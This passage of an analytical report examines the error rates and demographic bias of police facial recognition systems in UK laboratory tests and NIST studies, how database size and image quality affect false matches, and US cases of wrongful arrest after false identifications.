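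The same reasoning applies to the lowest rate in the test, 0.04% for white subjects at a threshold of 0.80. Its standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) is also 0.04%. The two are equal when one person accounts for all of a group's errors, and the breakdown by sex shows that this person was a woman. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that at certain settings the system produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That ratio is correct for rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, but the 0.1% appears to rest on a single white volunteer. If one more or one fewer white woman had been falsely matched, the ratio could be very different. The direction of the difference is secure, because chance would produce a gap as large as the one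 between white subjects and the rest less than once in 1,000 tests.

The sample of 401 people was large enough to show a big difference at 0.80 but too small to rule one out at 0.85. The results at lower thresholds make chance a less convincing explanation for the result at 0.85, because more people are falsely matched as the threshold drops and most of them are still Black or Asian.

The laboratory nevertheless treats a system as "equitable" (fair between groups) if the differences are not statistically significant. This standard is weak because more systems would pass a test with fewer people. The laboratory explained that it needed a cohort of this size because real differences would be harder to detect in a smaller one.

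### Who bears the error

The group rates classify searches by the person in the probe. In a retrospective search, that person is the unknown suspect, and a false match leads police away from them. The risk falls on people in the database who resemble the suspect, because the software may add them to a candidate list and police may then investigate them. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so the FPIR for Black women in probes indirectly measures the risk to Black women in the database.

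In live and officer-initiated recognition, by contrast, the risk falls on the person in front of the camera.

Wrong candidates tend to resemble the person in the probe, so their demographics depend heavily on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results for different mixes of probes, using the top candidate in non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of probes from all six groups, 37% of the wrong top candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the probes by police arrest numbers, the share of Black women fell to 9% and the share of white men rose to 29%. It concluded that the mix of probes can affect equitability more than algorithmic bias does.

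As a statement about who fills the candidate lists, this is right. It does not make the bias unimportant, because the two effects multiply. The number of false positives from a group's probes is the number of non-mated searches for that group times its FPIR. Here are 10,000 non-mated searches in the same proportions as the arrests, with the rates from the test at 0.8:

| Person in the probe | Searches | FPIR at 0.8 | Searches returning an innocent person |
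|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,919 | 0.0% | 0 |
| White women | 1,331 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Black men | 858 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Asian men | 724 | 5.3% | 38 |
| Black women | 101 | 9.9% | 10 |
| Asian women | 68 | 3.0% | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.55% | 55 |

Nearly all the false positives come from searches for Asian and Black people, which make up about 18% of all searches. Black women have the highest false positive rate, but Asian men account for more than two thirds of the errors because police arrest far more of them. Campaigners who looked only at the highest rate would overlook Asian men. Their rate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

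A small group carries little weight in the 0.55% average. If every search for a Black woman returned an innocent person, the average would still be only about 1.5%.

These numbers can't be applied directly to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million images in very different demographic proportions. A sixth of the test database was Black women, far more than their share of arrests, and this probably increased the number of Black women among the wrong candidates. The calculation still shows why police need to know both the rate and the number of searches for each group.

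### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. Forces complained of fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. According to its own documents, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but described "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

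The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many real suspects the police stopped finding, because it counts true and false matches together. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the true matches. Suppose police images scored as well as the test photographs. If only 14% of searches returned anyone at the higher threshold, at most about 15% had a true match to find. At the lower threshold, roughly 41 of every 56 searches that produced a "lead" would then have returned only the wrong people.

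However, real police images are often much worse than the test photographs, and a blurred picture of the right person may get a low score. The higher threshold may also have removed many true matches. The forces could have tested their complaint by comparing confirmed identifications before and after the change, rather than potential matches, which include false ones.

The main argument for the police concerns what happens after the search. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that police treat results as intelligence, not evidence, and that after an operator and an investigator have made the usual checks, police must look for other evidence before acting on a match. On this view a low threshold is reasonable, because a false candidate takes some staff time, while a missed candidate may leave a violent offender unidentified. The police chiefs' documents also record that, as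 of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Critics reply that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Wilding and Boffey note that forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, which could mean thousands of misidentified suspects. Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the study of London's live trials, asked whether facial recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time. This is a good argument against judging a search tool by its number of leads, since that number includes false ones.

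The critics also object to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had heard about the bias only a week earlier. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

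Both sides have a point, but their claims are not equally well supported. Human checking could prevent most of the harm, but the laboratory left it out of the test, so the results provide no evidence that it does. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is reassuring only if forces would recognise and report them, and it doesn't cover people whom police visited or questioned but didn't arrest. The critics have shown that the software produces uneven errors and that police knowingly returned to a setting with more of them. They have not shown how many innocent people suffered as a result.

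The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office gives a TPIR of over 99% for the operational setting. In the test, the TPIR was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police were probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the differences between groups were large and statistically significant.

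The same summary says the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". But false positives at such a setting can occur in any search for someone who isn't in the database, and the Home Office does not say how common those searches are.

### Earlier evidence from Gender Shades and NIST

Buolamwini and Gebru had shown years earlier, in *Gender Shades* (2018), that averages could hide such differences. They tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were 88% to 94% accurate overall. None had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women ranged from about 21% to 35%.

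*Gender Shades* tested products that guessed whether a face was male or female. The products did not compare faces with a database, so their error rates are not rates of false matches, although people often cite the study as proof that facial recognition misidentifies Black women. The study's lasting contribution was its method of reporting results for combinations of skin type and sex. The same method reveals the 9.9% for Black women in the Cognitec test.

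For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested identity matching by 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million images of 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In high-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Women had more false positives than men, but this difference was smaller than those between ethnic groups.

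Two of the 2019 findings show that bias varies between algorithms. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter and that developers can reduce the differences. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Vendors and police forces have relied on this second finding ever since.

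NIST now publishes results by age, sex and region of birth for algorithms in its ongoing one-to-one test. Many of these algorithms still have their highest false match rate among older women born in West Africa, although the gap varies widely between developers. These results come from single comparisons of good portraits. They can help a buyer choose between products, but they don't give the false match rate for a police search at a particular threshold.

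### Do the best algorithms treat everyone alike?

Defenders of the technology argue that the Cognitec results come from an ageing product and that the best current algorithms show no detectable difference between groups. The National Physical Laboratory has tested three other products on the same volunteers and filler images, so this claim can be checked.

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, broke down the laboratory's results by group for the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. In the live part of the test, volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times, and the laboratory later used the software to compare the video with the filler images. At the default threshold of 0.60, the software falsely matched seven people, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none were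 white. Mansfield judged that the imbalance was not statistically significant and that the system was equitable at that setting.

A calculation casts doubt on this. White volunteers accounted for 45% of the recorded walks, so if everyone had the same risk, seven falsely matched people would include no white person only about 1.5% of the time. The laboratory itself compared white subjects with Asian and Black subjects combined in the later Cognitec test, which weakens the objection that this comparison was chosen after seeing the result.

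The pattern by age is harder to attribute to chance. All seven people were aged 21 to 30, a group that made up 26% of the walks. By chance, all seven would fall in the same age group, whichever of the four it was, only about once in 4,000 tries. Even this small sample therefore gave evidence of a difference between age groups at the recommended threshold.

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 Black people, eight Asian people and three white people, differences the laboratory called significant. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above, and warned that settings allowing more false alerts would probably produce them disproportionately among Black and Asian people.

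The next test covered the Israeli company Corsight's live system, with the same street video and about 180,000 filler images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, all from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Judging by the rates, the woman accounted for five of the seven, in about ten walks past the cameras. The laboratory rightly said that three people are too few to reveal a difference between groups, but it still classified the system as equitable at that threshold. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups were significant.

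The Corsight evaluation also tests whether a difference matters in practice. At a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the laboratory expected an FPIR of 0.267% for Black women. It called the system inequitable because that rate is above the 0.1% ceiling in police guidance. With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate was 0.027%, and the laboratory called the same software at the same threshold equitable. This is a sensible way to judge the risk to one passer-by, which is ten times lower with the smaller watchlist, but Black women would still make up just as large a share of the people wrongly flagged.

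Essex Police, who use Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, had paused their live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Idemia's algorithm, which the Home Office has bought to replace Cognitec's, had the best results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those values gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0%, so error rates did not differ between groups.

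To see whether the algorithm itself treats groups more evenly, one has to lower the threshold until errors appear, and then compare products at settings where their overall rates are similar:

| Software and threshold | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Corsight, 40 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
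| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Idemia, 2,010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

The Corsight test used street video and the other two used photographs, so its row is not strictly comparable. Even so, the table shows the difference between a gap that is too small to measure and an algorithm with smaller gaps, which defenders tend to confuse. Corsight's differences look much like Cognitec's once the threshold is low enough to produce a similar number of errors. The stricter setting makes the gap too small to measure but doesn't remove its cause. Idemia's algorithm has much smaller gaps even when it makes errors, and its rate for Black subjects is less than twice its rate for white subjects. At 2,010, only the difference by age was statistically significant. The differences by ethnicity could be due to chance, although they are in the same direction as in the other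 tests.

The reply is therefore partly right. A developer can build an algorithm with far smaller differences between groups, and the Home Office appears to have bought one. But if the searches were independent, zero false positives in 3,914 searches is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300, or about 19 false positives in a month of 25,000 searches. The test is even weaker for a single group. None of the 60 Black women produced a false positive above 3,051, but there would be a 5% chance of that result even if about one Black woman in 20 were prone to them.

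The perfect score also comes from good photographs. The testers generally took a second picture if the first was out of focus or the subject's eyes were shut, and they photographed each volunteer over one or two days, so nobody had aged between the reference image and the probe. Mansfield warned that the system might not perform the same with poorer images.

The Home Office's summary of the Idemia result says that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", which is accurate. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", which leaves out the condition about settings. That condition matters because Cognitec's software also had such a setting. At 0.90 it made no false matches in any group, but the police abandoned a stricter threshold within about a month because it returned too few leads.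 In November 2026 police inspectors still found that the algorithm in use was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

Idemia's algorithm should make a strict threshold easier to keep, because using one in the test lost no true matches. True matches are likely to score lower when police images are blurred or badly lit, and forces may again want to lower the threshold to recover them. Whether the new system treats people more equally will then depend on how far they lower the threshold.

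## Why test results change in real police searches

Good test results suggest that software will rarely be wrong in police use only if the police searches resemble the test. The images need to be about as good, the database about as large, and the people about as easy to tell apart, and officers need to run searches the way the testers did. Real searches often differ from the test in several of these ways at once, and the differences cause different errors. For instance, a blurred image mostly makes the software miss people, while a larger database mostly adds false matches.

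### Poor images

In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's software, the faces measured about 200 pixels between the eyes. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole face in surveillance footage is often smaller than 112 by 112 pixels, the standard input size for recognition software.

Even a modest drop in image quality has a large effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the miss rate of the best algorithm for mugshots rose about 18-fold, to roughly one search in 30, when it had to match pictures from a kiosk to visa photographs. People using a kiosk stand close to the camera and usually cooperate, unlike suspects on CCTV.

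Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of different image defects. They made 50,000 artificial faces with the image generator StyleGAN3 and used a second program to label each face by race, sex and age. In each run, they drew 167 faces as the database, in roughly the racial mix of the United States, and 167 faces as probes, of which 83 were in the database and 84 were not. They then degraded the probes in one way at a time and searched with ArcFace, a well-regarded open-source model, at the threshold its developers recommend. They repeated the procedure 256 times.

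| Defect in the probe | False positives | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Fell as the image got worse | Rose sharply |
| Low resolution | Fell as the image got worse | Rose sharply |
| Turned head | Changed little | Rose sharply |
| Low contrast | Could be frequent | Rose less |
| Too much brightness | Could be frequent | Rose less |

Overall, false positives were most common when the image was close to its original quality. Cuellar and colleagues attribute this to how similarity scores change with image quality. A sharp probe image scores fairly high against anyone who looks like the person in it, and a few lookalikes pass the threshold. Blur lowers the scores of both lookalikes and the right person, so at a fixed threshold the software reports fewer matches, both false and correct. This is dangerous in practice because an investigator has the least reason to doubt a match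 when the image looks ideal.

The exceptions in the table probably arise because a washed-out face loses the details that set it apart but keeps its general shape, and so resembles more people. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, has found stronger exceptions. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of lecture slides, shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a different person, and false matches becoming more common as the head turns away from the camera. A neural network can behave unpredictably on images unlike those it learned from, so he advises keeping such images out of the system altogether. Whether a poor image protects innocent people or endangers them therefore depends on the defect and on the software. (In their discussion, Cuellar and colleagues write that both kinds of error increase with degradation. Their own results show this only for missed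 matches.)

The highest rate of missed matches in the experiment was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. One reason is that degradation pushes true matches below the threshold. Another is that the database was tiny, so each probe had at most 167 chances to resemble a stranger. The ratio therefore can't be applied to a police database of millions.

Black women tended to have the highest false positive rate and white men often had the lowest, though the gap narrowed as the images got worse. Black and Asian women also had more missed matches, and that gap widened as the images got worse. White faces outnumbered Black ones in the database by nearly five to one, so an excess of Black faces can't explain the false positives. The image generator might explain them, because only about 5% of its faces were labelled Black, and the setting that controls variety pulled every face towards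 an average one. The artificial Black faces may therefore resemble each other more than real ones do. The result agrees with the tests on real photographs but adds little to their evidence.

The experiment was also easier than a police search in one respect. When the person was in the database, the probe image was a degraded copy of the stored picture, whereas police compare two different photographs that may have been taken years apart.

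Developers can train software specifically for small, low-quality images. Luevano and colleagues did this and found that the settings with the best average accuracy did not spread errors more evenly across racial groups.

### Database size

Suppose that the person in the probe is not in the database, and that the software compares the probe with each of the *N* people who are. The chance that one comparison stays below the threshold is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them stay below it is (1 − FMR)^*N*. In every other case the search returns an innocent person, so

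FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out this formula. The simpler *N* × FMR approximates it well only when the result is small.

The formula can also carry a test result from one database size to another without anyone knowing the FMR. If a test with *N*₁ people gave FPIR₁, then for *N*₂ people

FPIR₂ = 1 − (1 − FPIR₁)^(*N*₂ ÷ *N*₁)

The UK laboratory tested Cognitec's software on about 180,000 images. The Police National Database holds about 19 million, or 106 times as many. At a threshold of 0.80, 97.3% of non-mated searches in the test returned nobody. Multiplying 0.973 by itself 106 times leaves about 6%, so the other 94% of searches would return an innocent person. Here is the same calculation for several sizes:

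| Images in the database | FPIR at threshold 0.85 | FPIR at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 180,000 (the test) | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 14% |
| 5 million | 5.4% | 53% |
| 19 million | 19% | 94% |

(The 19% is imprecise because the laboratory rounded its result to 0.2%. The unrounded figure could put it anywhere between 15% and 23%.)

These numbers illustrate how quickly a small rate can grow. They are not estimates for the Police National Database, because the comparisons are not independent. The software confuses some faces with many others and some with almost none, so as the database grows, many of the new false matches occur in searches that would have returned an innocent person anyway.

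In the test, the false positive rate at 0.80 ranged from zero for white men to 9.9% for Black women. Applying the formula separately to women and men in each of the three ethnic groups, then averaging the results over the volunteers, lowers the 94% to about 48%. Differences between individuals within each group would lower it further. The images are also not independent, because some of the roughly 116,000 people in the 180,000 pictures appeared several times.

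Police records also suggest that 94% is too high. In the police chiefs' documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, 56% of searches returned a potential match at the usual setting, which was probably 0.80 or lower. If 94% of non-mated searches had returned a potential match, and mated searches had done so at least as often, the figure for all searches would have been at least 94%. Poor police images, which lower the scores, may explain part of the difference.

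According to NIST, the formula doesn't hold for every product, and some keep the same FPIR however large the database is. The laboratory tested Cognitec's software at only one database size, so its results don't show whether the software's FPIR changes with size. Repeating the same searches against 18,000 and 1.8 million images would show this at modest cost.

A buyer can still use the formula to spot a misleading comparison. Cuellar and colleagues list a false positive rate of 0.0001% for facial recognition, against 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and about 1% for firearms, and conclude that facial recognition is more accurate than many older forensic methods. But the 0.0001% rate is for one comparison between two good photographs. At that rate, a search of 19 million images would produce about 19 false matches on average, so the rate is little help in judging how facial recognition compares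 with a fingerprint examiner in a police database search.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, studied a different effect of size. They modeled how often a technique picks the right person out of a group that always includes that person. The model's two parameters describe how much identifying information the technique extracts and how unevenly that information is spread across people. After fitting these parameters to results from small groups, they can predict the success rate in a larger one. For example, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right about 21% of the time among 10,000.

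Techniques that identify people by their writing style lose most of their accuracy beyond a few hundred or a few thousand people. Face recognition stays accurate in much larger groups. Rocher and colleagues used results for FaceNet, an early neural network from Google, on up to a million faces to predict that it would pick the right person out of all 7.53 billion people on Earth 62% of the time.

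The 62% is a rough figure. For techniques based on machine learning, the model's typical error was 10 percentage points when it predicted results for a group ten times larger, and 23 points for a group a thousand times larger. The FaceNet prediction extrapolates to a group more than 7,000 times larger. Today's leading algorithms are also far better than FaceNet.

Rocher is also one of the benchmark critics quoted earlier. Canmetin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that accuracy could fall much further in nationwide policing, which would increase false matches. The research supports the claim about accuracy, though the fall is slow for faces. It doesn't directly measure whether false matches would increase, because the model doesn't include searches for people who aren't in the database.

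### The people in the database

Two databases of the same size can produce very different numbers of false matches if their demographic makeup differs. NIST predicts the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for a person by multiplying the number of people from each group in the database by the false match rate between that group and the person's own, then adding the results.

Grother's slides include the rates for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, on application photographs of men aged 20 to 35. NIST had set the threshold for a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Between two men born in Poland the actual rate was about 1 in 24,000, and between two men born in Ghana it was about 1 in 1,550. Between a man from Poland and a man from Ghana it was one in a million or less. The full formula then gives these FPIRs for databases of 1,000 young men:

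| Database | Person in the probe born in Poland | Person in the probe born in Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men born in Poland | 4% | 0.1% or less |
| 1,000 men born in Ghana | 0.1% or less | 48% |

All four cases use the same software, threshold and number of people. The advertised rate of 1 in 33,000 would suggest about 3%, so nobody could have predicted the 48% from it. The example is extreme, since no police database consists only of men from one country, and it repeats the assumption of independence that made the 94% too high. But a police force can't assume that the test's average applies to it if its database or suspects differ from those in the test.

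Age also affects accuracy, mainly by increasing missed matches. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. He adds that some algorithms do much better. Canmetin and colleagues object that the UK laboratory's tests included few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although police cameras scan schoolchildren.

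Identical twins are a smaller gap in the evidence. The volunteers in the Cognitec test included one pair, whose pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do. The laboratory left those comparisons out of its false positive results. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of Americans, by Grother's figures, so a database of a million Americans would contain roughly 7,000 of them.

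### Searches without a threshold

The way officers run the search can matter more than the images, the database or the people in it. Many police systems, like NIST's investigation mode, return a list of the most similar faces however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the database, every name on that list is wrong, and the human reviewer is the only protection against a false match.

In the Cognitec test, with no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches (those where the person was in the database), a success rate of 99.91%. But the same setting would have returned innocent people in all 3,914 non-mated searches. The laboratory allowed up to 200 candidates per search, though it says that police lists may be shorter. Garvie (2023) writes that in the United States they range from no photographs to hundreds, depending on the quality of the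 probe and how the agency has set up its system.

The probability that the first name on the list is right is the share of searches in which the culprit is in the database, multiplied by the rate at which the software ranks that person first. If the culprit is in the database in 40% of searches and the software has Cognitec's rate of 99.91%, the first name is right about 40% of the time, and a perfect algorithm would do hardly any better. A benchmark can't measure how often the culprit is in the database, because that depends on who commits crimes in the area and whom the police have photographed before.

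Longer candidate lists add many innocent people for each extra culprit. In an older test with 1.6 million people in the database, NIST found that the right person was among the first 50 candidates in 97% of searches and among the first 200 in 97.5%. Over 200 such searches, the longer lists would include one more culprit but add 30,000 names, nearly all belonging to innocent people.

When police search without a threshold, a poor image can also produce a false lead where the experiment on artificial faces would have recorded a miss. In that experiment, blur reduced false positives because it pushed lookalikes' scores below the threshold. In a police search there is no threshold to exclude the lookalikes, but blur still lowers the right person's score. If that score falls below a lookalike's, an innocent person moves to the top of the list.

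A threshold gives less protection if the operator can lower it. Grother illustrates this with a version of Clearview AI's process. A search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody, but the operator can repeat it at 42, which returns two leads. A force that works this way has the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of the lowest threshold it is prepared to try, so the benchmark result for the first threshold no longer describes its searches.

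Officers sometimes alter the image too. Cuellar and colleagues mention a documented case in which an officer pasted facial features from sharper photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching. Algorithm tests are designed to exclude manipulated evidence, subjective judgment and cognitive bias, which the Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science*, a report on American police, lists among the sources of error.

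### What benchmarks are for

Defenders of NIST's benchmark reply that critics fault it for not doing something it was never designed to do. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, said their results would help people compare algorithms and judge what the technology can do "with portrait images". Comparing algorithms requires testing them all on the same pictures under the same known conditions. A test on whatever images a police force happened to have that month would be more realistic, but nobody could tell whether a better score came from better software or easier pictures.

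The benchmark includes more than perfect portraits. The 2018 edition had three smaller sets of less controlled photographs, and Canmetin and colleagues acknowledge that webcam pictures now make up 14% of the images. NIST has a separate programme, Face in Video 2024, for searches involving people who are not posing for the camera.

The strongest argument in the defence is that the technology has improved greatly on difficult pictures. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match at a threshold that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would pass. Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it using later pictures. By 2026, leading algorithms ranked him first even from a photograph in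 full profile. They still did poorly on a few pictures, including one for which he was not among the first 50 candidates.

This is progress, and it weakens the critics' argument about images. A force with a current algorithm will find many people whom the software of ten years ago would have missed. But Grother was in the database in all of those searches. The demonstration shows that the right person now usually comes first, but it doesn't show what the same algorithms would have returned if he had been absent. He includes that condition in his own summary, writing that face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then, he lists exceptions for twins, covered faces and demographic differences.

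The critics' objections to how people use the scores are therefore stronger than their objections to the test. A benchmark gives a police force a good reason to choose one product over another, or to replace an old one. The force would need evidence from its own searches to claim that they rarely point to innocent people.

### Why so few tests use real searches

Unlike the benchmark, an operational test would use the images that police submit, the full database, and the thresholds and list lengths that officers choose. It could also estimate how often the culprit is in the database.

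One workable test would use closed cases in which DNA or other independent evidence had established who was in the picture. Testers would run the original CCTV still against the full database twice, once with that person's records and once without. The first search would show whether the software finds the right person from a real police image, and the second would show whom it returns when the right person is absent. Closed cases probably have better images than unsolved ones, so the results would somewhat overstate the software's accuracy, but much less than results from studio portraits do.

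Years ago, NIST tested 36 prototype algorithms on video and concluded that good results also require careful system design, databases of limited size and field tests to calibrate the technology, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*.

Few such tests exist, partly because the correct answer is usually unknown. A tester who photographs volunteers knows who is in each picture, but police searching for an unidentified suspect often never learn whether the person was in the database, so they can't tell whether an empty result is correct or a missed match. The Federation of American Scientists adds that there are no large collections of difficult images with known identities and demographic details, comparable to the passport and visa photographs that governments hold. Difficult images are also hard to sample fairly because they can be difficult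 in so many ways.

The other obstacle is lack of access, which a government could remove more easily. Police forces hold the images and search records, and Canmetin and colleagues say that outside researchers find it hard to do this work independently. They propose secure access to data from real deployments and legally binding minimum accuracy standards for high-stakes uses. These standards would need to specify the false positive rate at the force's own database size and threshold. If they specified only how often the software finds the right person, a system with no threshold could easily meet them.

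## What false identifications have done to people

The tests described so far stop at the false match and don't record what happens to the person it identifies. Harm here means what that person loses because of the match, such as liberty, money, a home, reputation or privacy. The kinds of harm, roughly from worst to mildest, are being jailed, arrested, stopped in the street, barred from a shop, questioned by police, and placed on a candidate list without ever learning of it.

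The order of severity is only rough, because one night in a cell on suspicion of luring a child can do more lasting damage than three days on suspicion of theft. There is also less evidence about the milder harms, since people who spend months in jail find lawyers and reporters, while nobody can complain about a search they don't know about.

### Months in jail

Police in St Louis, Missouri, arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after running a facial recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they had no corroborating evidence, and the picture was too poor for anyone to expect a reliable identification. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

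Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the error began when a bank investigator emailed a security camera still to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties received a message saying that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. The message didn't mention facial recognition, although the police could have asked the first county where the name came from.

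Williams lived in Oklahoma. In June 2021 she accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base, where guards checked her identity and found the warrants. She lost her job because of the arrest. When the last charges were dropped in mid-December, the Maryland authorities released her halfway across the country from home, with no phone or money.

In 2025 a woman used a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through Clearview AI's software, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance pictures of the fraudster, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card, so arresting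 Lipps would still have been wrong if the fraudster had copied a picture of her. Most of the dates of Lipps's time in jail are on record, but accounts of it differ.

Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* reports Lipps's account that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest on 14 July 2025. News reports round this to five or six months, and some attribute all of it to the software. But PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that she spent the first 108 days in Tennessee. According to her own court complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Tennessee held her while the authorities resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter.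 Fargo police told Sottile they could not tell whether probation or a fight over extradition explained the delay.

The mistaken identification clearly caused the 55 days Lipps spent in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Her days in Tennessee also began with it, but it is unclear how many of them she would otherwise have avoided.

The case against Lipps ended when bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. By then, her complaint says, she had lost her home, her car and other belongings, and had gone without her medication and dentures in custody. Prosecutors could still charge her again after the dismissal. She sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the judge to throw out the case, although the police chief at the time conceded "investigative errors"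 and said the tool should not have been used, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Three cases from Jacksonville

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account of Robert Dillon's arrest, though it presents his side of a lawsuit that no court has yet decided. In November 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph a computer monitor showing the security footage. The photograph, which led to Dillon's arrest, was blurry, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

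A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had the pictures searched and reported that Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features". The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. Two months after the incident, the restaurant manager picked Dillon out of six photographs. But she had told police that the man was a regular customer, and a number-plate search had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The investigating officer left both facts out of his warrant application.

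A deputy arrested Dillon at home, in front of his wife, in August 2024. He spent one night in jail. To make bail, he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck, and he then faced months of prosecution. His mugshot stayed online long after the charges had ended. People still approach him in public about the case, and he no longer feels comfortable being friendly to children.

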